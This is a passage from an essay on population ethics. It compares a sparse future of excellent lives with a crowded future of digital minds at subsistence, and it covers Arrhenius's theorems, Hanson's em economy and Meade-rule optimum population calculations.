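### Weighing misery more heavily

Suffering-focused views give misery more weight than happiness. The mildest kind multiplies negative welfare by some number before adding it up. In the basic example nobody is miserable, so the crowded future still ranks higher. But if 2% of the minds in each future have a welfare of −20, the crowded future ranks lower once each point of misery counts for about 1.23 points of happiness.

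How we apply extra weight to suffering matters when lives contain both happiness and suffering. The total view treats a painless, drab life and a roller-coaster life as interchangeable if each has a total welfare of +1. The Center for Reducing Suffering objects that the roller-coaster life may contain unbearable agony. If the extra weight applies to suffering within a life, many roller-coaster lives at +1 would count as bad.

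Arrhenius showed that the total view implies the very repugnant conclusion. For any population of excellent lives and any number of terrible ones, the terrible lives plus enough lives barely worth living would be better than the excellent lives. Suppose 100 billion minds have a welfare of −100 and 16 trillion have a welfare of +1. Their total is +6 trillion, more than the sparse future's 5 trillion. A defender of the total view who accepts the repugnant conclusion must also accept this.

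Giving misery more weight doesn't prevent this result. If misery counts tenfold, the terrible lives contribute −100 trillion, and a little over 105 trillion minds at +1 are enough to outweigh the sparse future. To prevent it altogether, a view must hold that no amount of happiness can make up for certain kinds of suffering. Like the strict form of the Asymmetry, such a view can imply that even the sparse future is bad. If the view applies only to extreme suffering, it faces the argument from small steps again, because pains also form a series in which each is only slightly worse than the one before.

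### Arrhenius's theorems

Arrhenius has proved that these difficulties do not come from a lack of ingenuity. Each of his theorems lists conditions that almost everyone would accept and shows that no ranking of populations satisfies all of them. *Reconstructing Arrhenius* counts six theorems. The simplest, which Eckersley took from the manuscript of a book by Arrhenius, has four conditions:

- Quality: some population of excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, of lives barely worth living.
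- Dominance addition: making everyone better off and adding new lives worth living doesn't make an outcome worse.
- Inequality aversion: for any group of well-off people, there is some larger number of badly off people such that it would be at least as good if everyone were at a single level in between.
- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one has the same welfare, which is higher than anyone's in the other, that one is better.

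Suppose the sparse future is the kind of population the quality condition describes, and that any life above zero and up to +2 is barely worth living. The proof then goes in a circle.

| Outcome | Comparison | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sparse future: 50 billion at +100 | At least as good as outcome 4 | Quality |
| 2. The 50 billion at +101, plus a vast number at +0.5 | At least as good as outcome 1 | Dominance addition |
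| 3. The same number as in outcome 2, all at +1 | At least as good as outcome 2 | Inequality aversion |
| 4. The same number again, all at +2 | Better than outcome 3 | Egalitarian dominance |

Outcome 4 is better than outcome 3, outcome 3 is at least as good as outcome 2, and outcome 2 is at least as good as the sparse future. So outcome 4 is better than the sparse future. But the quality condition implies that the sparse future is at least as good as outcome 4, and these can't both be true.

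The middle steps resemble Huemer's argument for the repugnant conclusion. Because he accepts that conclusion, he would drop the quality condition. To test whether dropping it is enough to avoid the problem, Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, replaced it with a weaker condition that even someone who accepts the repugnant conclusion might want to keep. Roughly, it is better to add some number of excellent lives than to add some number of horribly bad lives together with any number of lives barely worth living. A theory that satisfies this condition avoids the very repugnant conclusion.

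He keeps egalitarian dominance and adds three more conditions. Non-elitism means that one well-off person's slight loss can be made up for if enough worse-off people each gain at least as much. Weak non-sadism means that there is some number of bad lives such that adding any number of good lives instead would be at least as good. Non-extreme priority means that a slight gain for one person matters less than giving enough other people excellent lives instead of barely good ones. The proof is much longer, but it also derives a contradiction from a chain of comparisons.

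Each view gives up something in both theorems.

| View | First theorem | Second theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Total view, Thornley's view, views that give misery a fixed extra weight | Quality | Its weaker replacement |
| Average, variable-value and critical-level views | Dominance addition | Weak non-sadism |
| Critical-range view | Leaves quality and dominance addition unsettled | Leaves the replacement and weak non-sadism unsettled |
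| Parfit's lexical view | Inequality aversion | Non-elitism |
| Narrow person-affecting views | Transitivity, or egalitarian dominance if different minds exist in the two outcomes | The same |
| Views on which no happiness makes up for misery | Quality, if happy lives still add up | Non-extreme priority |

The entry for critical-level views assumes a critical level above +2. If the level were +0.5, for example, a vast population at +2 would rank above the sparse future, and accepting the view would mean giving up quality instead.

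Doubts about measuring welfare don't weaken the result much. Arrhenius assumes only that some lives are better than others for the people who live them, even when we compare different people's lives. He doesn't need to say that one life is a hundred times as good as another.

Giving up transitivity does less to avoid the theorems than it seems to. Arrhenius points out that we can restate them in terms of what someone ought to choose, without ranking the outcomes. They then lead to a situation in which every available option is wrong.

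Another response is to leave some comparisons open, as the critical-range view does. Eckersley proved that at least two comparisons in the circle must then be open, because if only one were, the others would settle it by transitivity. The critical-range view leaves exactly two open, namely whether the sparse future is at least as good as outcome 4 and whether outcome 2 is at least as good as the sparse future.

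Some people don't find one of the conditions compelling. Most of the theorems assume that making well-off people even happier can outweigh another person's misery. Simon Knutsson, who defends a suffering-focused view, thinks such trades are immoral and that a satisfactory theory should reject them, so he considers the theorems "non-issues". His reply is consistent, and it shifts the debate to whether one person's slight discomfort matters more than any number of excellent lives.

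### Do the alternatives really avoid the repugnant conclusion?

Spears and Budolfson argue that the usual contrast between the total view and its rivals comes from how economists define the repugnant conclusion. The standard definition compares two populations as if nobody else existed. Any real choice leaves some people unaffected, including at least everyone who has already died. Spears and Budolfson see no reason why these people's existence should make it less repugnant to choose drab lives over excellent ones, so they include them in the definition.

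The average view then loses its advantage. Suppose a trillion minds at −10 live somewhere beyond our reach. Adding the sparse future, with its 50 billion excellent lives, would bring the average over everyone to about −4.8, while adding four trillion minds at +1 would bring it to −1.2. On the average view, the four trillion drab lives are therefore better than the 50 billion excellent ones, though they are worse even on the total view.

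The unaffected minds need not be miserable. If there are a thousand trillion of them at +0.4, adding new lives changes the average only slightly, by an amount that depends on how many are added and how far they are above or below +0.4. The average view then works almost exactly like a critical-level view with a critical level of +0.4, and it favors the crowded future. The real situation may be close to this if animals count, since there are so many of them and their lives might be near zero.

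Spears and Budolfson consider views that, like the average and variable-value views, become less and less sensitive to a small group as the rest of the population grows. They prove that, given a few standard assumptions, every such view implies the very repugnant conclusion for some unaffected population. They also show that critical-level views imply a version of this conclusion.

| Group | Members | Value |
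|---|---|---|
| First | 100 billion at −100 and a trillion at +1 | −14.5 trillion |
| Second | 50 billion at +100 and ten trillion at +2 | −25.25 trillion |

The first group ranks higher, although all its members are worse off than everyone in the second. For views that give priority to the worst off, Spears and Budolfson widen the definition again to include tiny changes to people who already exist.

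*Repugnant conclusions* (2021), by Dean Spears and Mark Budolfson, concludes that the repugnant conclusion cannot help anyone choose between theories of population ethics, and that avoiding it should not be a core goal of the field. This is a stronger position than the statement by Zuber and colleagues, which Spears and Budolfson also signed.

Spears and Budolfson's result does not cover every view. It assumes, among other things, that the ranking of populations is complete and transitive, that it doesn't depend on who the individuals are, and that tiny changes in welfare don't cause jumps in value. Economists usually accept these assumptions, but Spears and Budolfson note that some philosophers reject each one. The theorem doesn't apply to Parfit's lexical view, which leaves some comparisons imprecise, or to person-affecting views, on which it matters who the individuals are.

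The redefinition is also open to dispute. A commenter in the forum thread *Spears and Budolfson Repugnant Conclusions* wrote that Spears and Budolfson do not seem to deny that the average view prefers the few excellent lives in Parfit's original case. An average theorist could add that the unaffected minds are relevant, because in a miserable universe many contented newcomers do something valuable that a few ecstatic ones do not. Anyone who shares Blackorby's belief that Euclid's happiness should make no difference will find this unconvincing, but the average theorist rejects that belief.

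Every view has drawbacks, but they may not be equally serious. On the total view, enough drab lives are better than the sparse future, whatever other lives exist. On the average view, this is true only with some background populations, and someone might reasonably prefer a view that gives a bad answer in some cases to one that gives it in all of them. The theorems can't settle this, because they show only that a set of conditions is inconsistent, not which condition is false.

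A person who prefers the sparse future can therefore be consistent if she accepts one of the unwelcome implications in the table, such as that ten trillion contented minds would make the world worse than having none, or that a small loss to the best-off minds can cancel a larger gain for a million times as many. A person who prefers the crowded future because its total is higher can also be consistent, but he has to accept that a future with 100 billion minds in torment would be better than the sparse one if it also contained enough minds at +1.

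## Would life at subsistence be worth living for a digital mind?

The crowded future has positive total welfare only because the example assigns each of its ten trillion minds a welfare of +1. Hanson's labour market determines an em's income but not its welfare, since an em on that income could be delighted, bored or desperate. Two people can therefore accept the total view and still disagree about the crowded future, because they have different expectations of what its inhabitants' lives would be like.

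The example also assumes that welfare rises with resources. That is reasonable for humans, whose comforts mostly cost money, but it may be wrong for software. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery could easily change how pleasant or unpleasant an emulated mind's experience feels. If so, we can't work out how happy such minds would be by imagining ourselves in their place. Ten trillion minds at subsistence might have wonderful lives, in which case the sparse future would lose its advantage in quality, or they might be miserable at the same low cost to their owners.

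### Why poor ems might be content

In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Caplan quoted on Econlib, Hanson writes that ems would be free from hunger and illness, and that automation would leave most of them with jobs that are at least modestly challenging. He also thinks poverty would hurt less, because being poor is not a sign of failure in a society where almost everyone is poor.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2016) summarises the rest of the optimistic case in *Book Review*, which discusses Hanson's book. Crime and unemployment would be low, and virtual luxuries would cost almost nothing. Some ems would get very little leisure, but most of them would be copies of people who love hard work and do not miss time off.

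Bostrom describes a similar possibility, in which ems work in mountaintop palaces or beside a lagoon. He thinks their state of mind matters more than the scenery. If people do most jobs best in a state of "joyful eagerness", owners who care only about profit would want joyful workers.

Hanson has a more general reason to think that competition would leave much of human life intact. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that many habits that look like distractions from work are useful. A wandering mind notices hidden problems, and people who attend to their relationships often do better at work than people who attend only to the task. Love and sex help form those relationships. Breaks also make people more productive, and not only by motivating them. By Hanson's figures, which Alexander quotes, mental performance falls by about 0.1% per minute of work and recovers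 by about 1% per minute of rest. On those figures, an employer who wants the most output should give workers roughly a tenth of the working day off.

Hanson also finds it odd to think that lives centred on work have little value, since many of the people we most admire are workaholics. But admired workaholics have usually chosen their work and can stop. Their lives show that hard work is compatible with a good life, which doesn't establish that ems would have good lives if their work were dull or chosen by someone else.

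### Wanting to go on and being happy

In Hanson's scenario, the ems who leave the most copies are productive and willing to be copied at low pay. Happiness spreads only if it goes along with one of these traits. Holden Karnofsky makes the general point in *Was life better in hunter-gatherer times?*, where he writes that "adapting" to an environment means becoming good at competing to reproduce in it, and that a well-adapted animal may still be hungry, sick and violent.

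Willingness to be copied is evidence of a good life, since people tend to avoid what makes them miserable. But competition could weaken this evidence. Suppose three em lineages do the same job equally well and have equally good lives at any given wage. One judges its life accurately, one underrates it by five points and one overrates it by five. As wages fall, the pessimists are the first to refuse further copies, and the accurate judges stop when their welfare reaches zero. The optimists go on copying until they judge their lives barely worth living, when their true welfare is about −5, and they would still sincerely say that they were glad to exist.

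The five points are invented, and wages might stop falling earlier because ems cannot work on less than subsistence income. But these errors would not cancel out, as they might in an unselected population, because open competition would favour whoever made the most optimistic mistake.

The brain also seems to separate wanting from enjoying. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues found that mice with genetically raised levels of dopamine, a chemical involved in motivation, worked harder for a sweet reward than ordinary mice did, but their reactions to the taste showed no sign that they liked it more. An engineer who wanted tireless ems might look for a similar change, and would have no commercial reason to check whether it made them happier.

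One reply is that humans also evolved under competition, yet most people say they are fairly happy. Moderate happiness may therefore help minds like ours to function, in which case competition would preserve it in brain emulations (ems). Bostrom takes this argument seriously but finds it weak, because a disposition that helped hunter-gatherers may not help modified ems in an office. Cheerfulness may have spread because it showed other people that someone was healthy and well regarded, and an employer who can inspect a worker's record may have no use for that signal.

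Bostrom also considers that happy workers may be less efficient. Joyful people might be prone to flights of fancy, and an anxious determination to avoid mistakes might suit most jobs better. He imagines a worker on a steep treadmill with no break until its death 49 years from now. He does not predict such a future, but he says "we do not know that it is not so" and thinks it could be far worse than ordinary poverty.

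### What happens to leisure that does not pay

Hanson's defence of breaks and friendship applies only as far as they make ems more productive. If an hour of running time costs a dollar whether an em is working or resting, an em that rests for a tenth of the time must earn $1.11 per working hour to cover its costs, and one that rests for a third must earn $1.50. The second em will lose its job to the first unless the extra rest raises its hourly output by about a third.

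People devote much of their lives to humour, music, games, love and conversation. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom suggested that some of these pursuits survived because they displayed a person's fitness to others, and that minds with better ways of proving their abilities might give up such pursuits. Endless drab work might then maximise fitness. He worried that evolution has no general tendency to produce what we value, even though it has produced some of it so far.

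Alexander thinks technology would speed up the process. Stimulants already help people concentrate, and their main drawbacks are addiction and damage to health. A digital mind would have no body to damage, and its owner could restore it from a backup if a change went wrong. Employers might therefore keep every worker permanently focused. They might also control a worker's reward centre, the part of the brain that produces pleasure and motivation, so that only its task appealed to the worker. Alexander considers this worse than slavery, because a slave can at least wish to be elsewhere.

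The worker may not be worse off. If the owner uses the reward centre generously, the worker might feel intense pleasure all day. Alexander concedes that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to a world in which everyone is happy working eighteen hours a day because someone selected people who feel that way. He objects that the contented, drugged society in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* also offers security and full employment. He would rather defend his own values, even if they are provincial, than endorse whatever values competition produces.

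Bostrom adds that pleasure and pain might disappear in AI workers that were never human, because a motivation system built on explicit goals could work better than one built on rewards. Competition might even replace conscious minds with unconscious ones, in which case total welfare in the crowded future would be zero. Hanson doubts that such a replacement would happen early in an em economy, because nobody knows of a separate part of the brain that engineers could remove to eliminate self-awareness and leave everything else working.

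### Would employers copy the most docile people?

Even granting Hanson's scenario, Caplan challenged his optimism about it. Hanson predicts how ems will live by analogy with ordinary humans, but he also expects employers to copy a tiny, carefully chosen group. Caplan asked why employers would not choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. He also asked why, if ems can be free of hunger, pain and sickness, their creators would not threaten them with those things.

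In a later post on Econlib, Caplan explained why threats might work better on ems than on today's workers. An employer usually doesn't know how well a worker could perform, and so can't tell laziness from inability. With ems, the employer could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to excel and record the results. It could then punish any later copy that fell short. Caplan thought ems would be unlikely to rebel, and compared them to farm animals bred for docility.

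Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, another Overcoming Bias post, that ems might be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than people today but would still be recognisably human. He pointed out that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and that we still understand them by analogy with ourselves. He also argued that threats of pain motivate people only in the most routine physical labour. He thought the best model for ems was the few hundred most productive people alive, and said nobody thinks torture would improve their work.

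Caplan's example of scientists who built Stalin's bomb in fear of execution shows that fear can coexist with skilled work. Hanson replied that Soviet and Nazi slave labour was not known for its productivity. He then reviewed the economics of slavery in *The Future of Slavery*, also on Overcoming Bias. Enslaved people in complex jobs, or with chances to escape or sabotage the work, usually had some independence and could earn money, because owners got better work that way. Docility did not look especially valuable either, because the personality research he found linked it to agreeableness, which employers like, but more strongly to neuroticism, which lowers productivity.

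Caplan's two worries need separate answers. Employers who copy people who are content to serve have little need to threaten them, so the resulting ems may be quite happy, though someone could still object that their employers have wronged them. Threats are useful against workers who would rather do something else, and those workers are the ones likely to have lives not worth living. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 18*, *Superintelligence* also raises the possibility that AI minds could be much like slaves and that selection could make them like it.

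Hanson's own research does not rule out the second worry. He thinks plantation owners in the American South probably got more work out of enslaved people by threatening them, even though the threats made those people's lives worse. He also grants that a few jobs in an em economy might suit that kind of control. The history he cites supports his claim that most ems would not be slaves, but it does not show that the number of terrorised ems would be negligible.

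A commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that poverty gives ems some protection. If an em earns only 0.1% more than its running costs, an owner gains almost nothing by seizing its wages, and guarding it would soon cost more than the owner gained. But the commenter added that an owner could get around this by punishing one em harshly during training and then copying it. Every copy would remember the punishment, and the cost per copy would be tiny.

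### What poor people say about their lives

Hanson points out that almost everyone who lived before the last few centuries earned near-subsistence wages, as about a billion people still do. Caplan replied that this would not comfort any middle-class parent whose own child faced such a life. But if most people at subsistence judge their lives to be good, that is at least some evidence that brain emulations at subsistence would have lives worth living.

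*High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* is the most encouraging study. Published in 2024, it covered 2,966 people at 19 sites, most of which had estimated cash incomes below $1,000 per person a year. Average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10, and above 8 at four sites. *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People* cites earlier research that found high well-being among Inuit, Maasai and Amish people. *Happy just because* surveyed three Indigenous societies and found lower satisfaction, though still slightly above neutral.

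Other poor people are less satisfied. In *Making the Best of a Bad Situation*, Robert Biswas-Diener and Ed Diener (2001) interviewed 83 slum residents, sex workers and homeless people in Calcutta, who rated their lives overall at 1.93 on a scale from 1 to 3, just below neutral, but rated specific parts of their lives more favourably. In *Conceptual Referents, Personality Traits and Income-Happiness Relationship*, about 63% of people in the poorest two-fifths of the sample were dissatisfied with their lives, compared with 27% in the richest fifth.

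These results fit Hanson's idea that poverty hurts less where nearly everyone is poor, since the highest scores come from small communities and the low ones from places with visible inequality. But the studies used different questions and samples, so the pattern is only suggestive. The wording of the questions affects scores a good deal. The Gallup World Poll and the World Values Survey give similar averages for rich countries, but the World Values Survey finds more people with high scores in poor countries.

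There are several reasons to be cautious about applying this to digital minds. First, people with low cash incomes may have more than the bare minimum. Those in small-scale societies may hunt, grow food, build their own houses and rely on relatives. An em at subsistence has only what its wage buys, which is just enough to keep it running.

Second, the surveys include only people who survived long enough to answer. Karnofsky averages figures for modern foraging societies and finds that about 20% of children die before their first birthday and 35% before they are 15. Surveys of adults miss these lives, so they probably overstate how good life in such societies is on average. Ems would fare better in this respect because they would start life as adults and avoid childhood disease. But a survey of ems would also miss the unhappy ones if employers had already deleted them.

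The most serious problem is that digital minds, unlike humans, could be selected or designed to say they are happy. A Maasai herder isn't chosen for his job because he says he is happy, but selection would affect both how ems feel and how they describe their feelings. A company could also directly train an AI worker to express satisfaction. If ems reported an average of 6.8 out of 10, we would therefore learn much less from it than from the same figure for humans.

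### Where zero lies

Even reliable scores would not show whether a life is worth living, because a satisfaction scale does not mark the point at which life is neutral for the person living it. Many researchers treat the middle of the scale as neutral, but that is only a convention. In small surveys in Britain and Kenya, people typically put the neutral point at about 2 out of 10 or lower.

If zero welfare is at 5 out of 10, the average person in the 19 small-scale societies is 1.8 points above it. If it is at 2, she is 4.8 points above it. Someone who scores 4 has a life worth living if zero is at 2, but a life worse than nothing if it is at 5. We need to know which is right before we can use the total view to rank two populations, even if we know their satisfaction scores exactly.

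People also disagree about how to test whether a life is neutral. Hanson's test was whether poor people would rather be dead, but a commenter on Overcoming Bias objected that we should ask whether they would prefer never to have been born. The answers can differ because someone may want to go on living because she fears death or has children to look after, even though her life as a whole has contained more bad than good.

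Both questions are harder to interpret for an em. Engineers could strengthen its fear of deletion. Lineages with little fear of deletion might leave fewer copies, or more if employers prefer workers who don't mind being temporary. Either way, an em's attitude to its own death would reflect the demand for its labour as well as the quality of its life.

### One worker, three theories of welfare

Philosophers also disagree about what makes a life go well. In an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit sorted the main theories into three kinds. According to hedonism, welfare depends on how pleasant or unpleasant someone's experiences are. According to desire theories, it depends on whether they get what they want. According to objective list theories, some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

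For most humans, the three theories lead to broadly similar verdicts, because people tend to want and enjoy their friends and achievements. Selection and engineering can separate wanting and enjoyment from each other and from friendship and achievement, as the following examples of workers show.

| Worker | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys repetitive work, wants nothing else, has no friends | Good | Good | Poor |
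| Is anxious all day, but wants above all to go on working | Bad | Good | Poor |
| Has friends, music and pleasant work, but longs in vain to be free | Good | Mixed or bad | Fairly good |

The second worker matters most for the crowded future, because competition might produce workers of this kind if anxiety made people productive. Its life is excellent on a desire theory, but hedonism implies that its life is worse than no life at all and that each additional copy makes the world worse.

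Parfit gave a reason to doubt the first verdict. He imagined someone injecting you with an addictive drug, so that you wake each morning with an intense desire for another dose. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, and the supply never runs out. You satisfy this desire every day, but hardly anyone would think your life has improved. Parfit suggested that a desire theory should instead count what a person wants for her life as a whole, and most of us would prefer not to be addicts.

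That works for the addict because her wider preferences were in place before the drug. It helps less with an engineered worker, whose employer could shape those preferences too. A desire theorist can add that desires count only if they are informed, or only if nobody implanted them for profit. But then many workers in the crowded future may have few desires that count, and their welfare may be close to zero instead of high.

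Hedonism has the opposite weakness. It implies that a worker whose owner keeps its reward centre switched on has a superb life, even if it never has a thought of its own. Alexander's objection to such a future makes most sense on an objective list theory, since the worker lacks nothing it wants or would enjoy. An objective list theory also distinguishes between lives that feel the same from inside. In one scheme that Alexander draws from Hanson's ideas, an em takes a holiday every day, and each morning a company makes a thousand copies of it, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy starts the day cheerful, with memories of endless holidays. A hedonist would count that cheerfulness in full, but someone who values rest and friendship for their own sake may think a copy that only remembers them has missed out.

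So the +1 in the example could come from a painless routine, a strongly satisfied craving or a small share of the best things in life. Someone who accepts the total view still has to choose a theory of welfare before she can say which of these lives have positive welfare.

### How few bad lives it takes

Most of these disputes concern the typical digital worker. The total also depends on the worst-off ones, and because the typical life in the crowded future is so close to zero, a small minority can decide the result. Let p be the share of minds at −20, with the rest at +1. The total is then

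10 trillion × [(1 − p) × 1 − p × 20] = 10 trillion × (1 − 21p)

This total reaches zero when p is 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. At half that share, about 2.4%, it equals +5 trillion, the total for the sparse future when nobody there is miserable. The table gives both thresholds for milder and more severe misery.

| Welfare of each miserable mind | Share that cuts the total to +5 trillion | Share that cuts the total to zero |
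|---|---|---|
| −5 | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| −20 | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| −100 | 0.5% | 1.0% |

The sparse future's total is far less sensitive to misery, staying positive until about 83% of its minds are at −20. Assuming the same share of miserable minds in both futures hardly helps the crowded one, which then falls behind at about 2.5% instead of 2.4%.

Hanson puts the share of people in slavery at about 10% in the Roman Empire and the American South, and about 0.3% worldwide today. If the same shares of the crowded minds were at −20, the total would be −11 trillion at 10% and +9.4 trillion at 0.3%. The comparison is rough, because not every enslaved person has a life below zero and −20 is an invented number. But both shares have occurred in human societies, and on the total view they lead to opposite conclusions about which future is better.

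Even if Hanson is right that most ems would be free and reasonably well treated, that is therefore not enough. He also needs the share of very bad lives to stay within a few percent, so his concession that some jobs suit harsh control matters more than it seemed to in his argument with Caplan.

Copying makes that share harder to predict. Among humans, one cruel employer affects a limited number of people. Hanson notes that if slavery is legal and a single productive em becomes a slave, copies of it could fill an entire sector. In the crowded future, 2.4% of the population is 240 billion minds, which could all be copies of one worker in one large industry. If that worker is miserable, that industry alone would erase the crowded future's lead. Copying could also help the minds, because a developer that found and fixed the problem in the original could give every later copy a better life.

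Bostrom suggests an escape hatch that would let ems end their lives if existence became worse than annihilation. This would cut short many of the worst lives if the ems were able and willing to use it. But an owner who profits from a miserable worker has little reason to let it leave. And if competition has selected for minds that want to keep living, some may continue miserable lives even when they could end them.

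## Does competition produce the population that the total view recommends?

If misery is rare enough for the crowded future to keep its total of +10 trillion, that future is better than the sparse one on the total view. But someone who accepts the repugnant conclusion need not welcome free competition among digital minds, because the same resources could presumably also support a few trillion minds at some level between +1 and +100, and one of those populations may have a higher total than either future.

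In *Optimum population size*, Greaves uses Huemer's distinction between theoretical and practical versions of the repugnant conclusion. The theoretical version compares any populations we can imagine, and the total view implies it. The practical version is that, for any population we could actually bring about, we could bring about a better one in which every life is barely worth living. The total view implies this version only under special assumptions about how welfare falls as numbers grow.

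### When one more mind is worth its cost

In *Optimum population, welfare economics, and inequality*, Atkinson (2012) traces the basic idea to the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who weighed the happiness of extra people against the happiness everyone else loses by making room for them. The economist James Meade developed the reasoning in 1955. Partha Dasgupta built a fuller theory on it in 1969 and named the result the Meade rule.

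Suppose N minds share a fixed stock of resources equally, so that each has x. Write w(x) for the welfare of a mind with x, and w′(x) for the welfare that one more unit would add. Now create another mind. It enjoys w(x), but it also needs x units, which the others have to give up at a cost of w′(x) per unit. Extra minds raise the total until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens when

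w(x) = x · w′(x)

To get a number out of this rule, we need a particular welfare curve. Atkinson follows the United Nations' original Human Development Index and assumes that welfare depends on the natural logarithm of consumption. For digital minds, the same assumption gives

w(x) = k · ln(x / z)

Here z is the amount of resources at which life is neutral, and k sets how strongly welfare responds to resources. One more unit raises the welfare of a mind that has x units by k/x. Giving x units to a new mind therefore lowers the other minds' combined welfare by k, whatever the value of x. The new mind raises the total if its own welfare is above k and lowers it if below. The total peaks when each mind's welfare equals k, which means ln(x/z) = 1 and x = e · z, or about 2.72 times the neutral amount.

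Atkinson applied this calculation to human beings. He set the neutral point at $1.25 a day, then the international extreme poverty line, and found that total welfare peaked when each person consumed about $3.40 a day. Average world consumption was more than seven times that, so on these assumptions the total view favours many more people than there were. In the crowded future, it would instead favour fewer minds than there are.

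### Where the two futures lie on the curve

A mind in the sparse future has 200 times the resources of a mind in the crowded one and 99 more points of welfare. So k is about 18.7 and a crowded mind is at about 1.055z, which we can treat as subsistence. These fitted numbers, like all the others in this section that come from the two futures, are only illustrative because the welfare levels are invented.

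| | Minds | Resources of each | Welfare of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded future | 10 trillion | 1.055z | +1 | +10 trillion |
| Best population | 3.9 trillion | 2.72z | +18.7 | +73 trillion |
| Sparse future | 50 billion | 211z | +100 | +5 trillion |

The best population has about seven times the total welfare of the crowded future. In the crowded future, the last mind to arrive has a welfare of +1 but lowers the combined welfare of the others by 18.7 points. Cheaper hardware would not change this. If z fell to a thousandth of its value, the best population would be a thousand times larger, but each mind in it would still have a welfare of +18.7.

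A market goes past the peak because nobody who decides to make a copy loses those 18.7 points. Hanson's lender considers whether the copy can repay the loan, and the copy considers whether its own life is worth living. Maskin's *Commentary on Partha Dasgupta's Birth and Death* makes a similar point about parents. If each family favours its own children and decides for itself how many to have, the population ends up larger than if the whole generation decided together, because families give less weight to the burden their children place on others.

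The size of the gap depends heavily on the shape of the welfare curve. Each curve in the next table passes through both futures.

| Shape of the curve | Best welfare level | Best population | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | +18.7 | 3.9 trillion | +73 trillion |
| Sharper bend, levelling off just above +100 | +50 | 5.1 trillion | +254 trillion |
| Gentler bend, a square root minus a constant | +6.5 | 3.3 trillion | +22 trillion |
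| A power of x, with no neutral amount | Falls toward zero | No limit | No limit |

The result for the more sharply bent curve may look surprising. Dasgupta writes in *Birth and Death* that the stronger our aversion to risk and inequality, the lower the best standard of living, which in the limit falls to the point where life is neutral. Maskin likewise says that on a very sharply bent curve the best population is large and its members' lives are only barely good. In the table, the best amount of resources per mind does fall, from 2.72z to 2z. But a mind with 2z is already halfway up this curve, at +50, because the first resources above z raise welfare the most. So minds can be poor compared with those in the sparse future and still be far above zero.

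On the last curve, every life is above zero, however few resources it has. Each doubling of the population adds about 9.5% to the total, so the practical repugnant conclusion is true and crowding is always an improvement. The case for endless copying on the total view therefore needs both the repugnant conclusion and minds whose lives never become bad as their resources run out.

We can't be sure of the shape of the curve even for humans. Maskin questions the two usual reasons for thinking that it bends. One is that people dislike inequality, but he thinks this should affect how we combine different people's welfare, and the total view just adds welfare up. The other is that people dislike risk, but this problem involves no risk. The curve might still bend for other reasons, for example because food matters more than a second car, but that reason is weaker for a program that has no body to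 feed.

### When extra workers pay their way

A fixed stock of resources is a poor model of an economy in which the minds are also the workers. Suppose instead that output is proportional to Nᵃ, where a is between 0 and 1, and that the minds share the output equally. A new worker then adds a · x to output and consumes x, so the others give up only (1 − a) · x, at a cost of (1 − a) · k points. The peak moves to

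x = z · e¹⁻ᵃ

If a is zero, the result is the same as the earlier one. If a is close to 1, each worker produces nearly as much as it consumes, and the best population is very large and very poor. In the table, k stays at 18.7.

| a | Best resources per mind | Best welfare level | Crowded future's share of the best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.72z | +18.7 | 14% |
| 0.7 | 1.35z | +5.6 | 41% |
| 0.9 | 1.11z | +1.9 | 85% |
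| 0.95 | 1.055z (subsistence) | +1 | 100% |

The row for 0.9 fits Barnett's example with land, in which the exponents for labour and capital were 0.6 and 0.3. If workers and capital grow together, output is proportional to N to the power 0.9. The crowded future then falls only 15% short of the best total, and someone who accepts the total view might think the loss too small to justify policing every copy. If machines without welfare did most of the work, however, another mind would add little to output and the exponent a would be low. Atkinson notes that the best population is smaller in that case.

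These percentages depend on keeping the welfare curve fixed while a changes. At a = 0.7, the 50 billion minds of the sparse future would produce much less than before, and each would have a welfare of about +31 rather than +100. If we instead make welfare respond more strongly to resources, so that both futures keep their original welfare levels, k rises to about 62 and the best total is again seven times that of the crowded future. This is because the welfare levels in the two futures already determine how quickly welfare falls as the population grows, whether it falls because minds divide a fixed stock or because each extra worker produces less.

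The calculation also assumes that the workers share the whole output. In a competitive market with a = 0.7, they would earn only 70% of it, and the rest would go to the owners of land, energy and other scarce inputs. When a new copy drives down the pay of other workers, these owners gain what the workers lose. So on the total view, it matters a great deal what the owners do with the money.

Competition reaches the best population only if subsistence is at or above the peak. Total welfare then rises until consumption falls to subsistence, where a market stops. This could happen if each extra worker produces almost as much as it consumes, as in the last row of the table, and the population is then the crowded future at +1. It could also happen if minds cannot work without a fairly good life. With a fixed stock of resources, subsistence would have to be at least 2.72z, which would give every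 worker a welfare of at least +18.7. Subsistence might be that high if the rest and friendship that Hanson expects to survive competition take enough resources, but there would then be little reason to call the result repugnant.

Dasgupta also studied populations that change over time, as Greaves explains. If doubling both workers and capital doubles output, the population can grow exponentially without limit on the best path. If doubling both less than doubles output, as must eventually happen on a finite planet, the best path settles at a constant population. Digital minds might spread well beyond one planet, but they would still need energy and matter.

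### Minds that are better at being happy

So far every mind has had the same welfare curve, and digital minds have differed from human workers only in their lower living costs. Engineers could build minds with very different curves. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as a being that is "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources", and they list nine ways in which digital minds might qualify.

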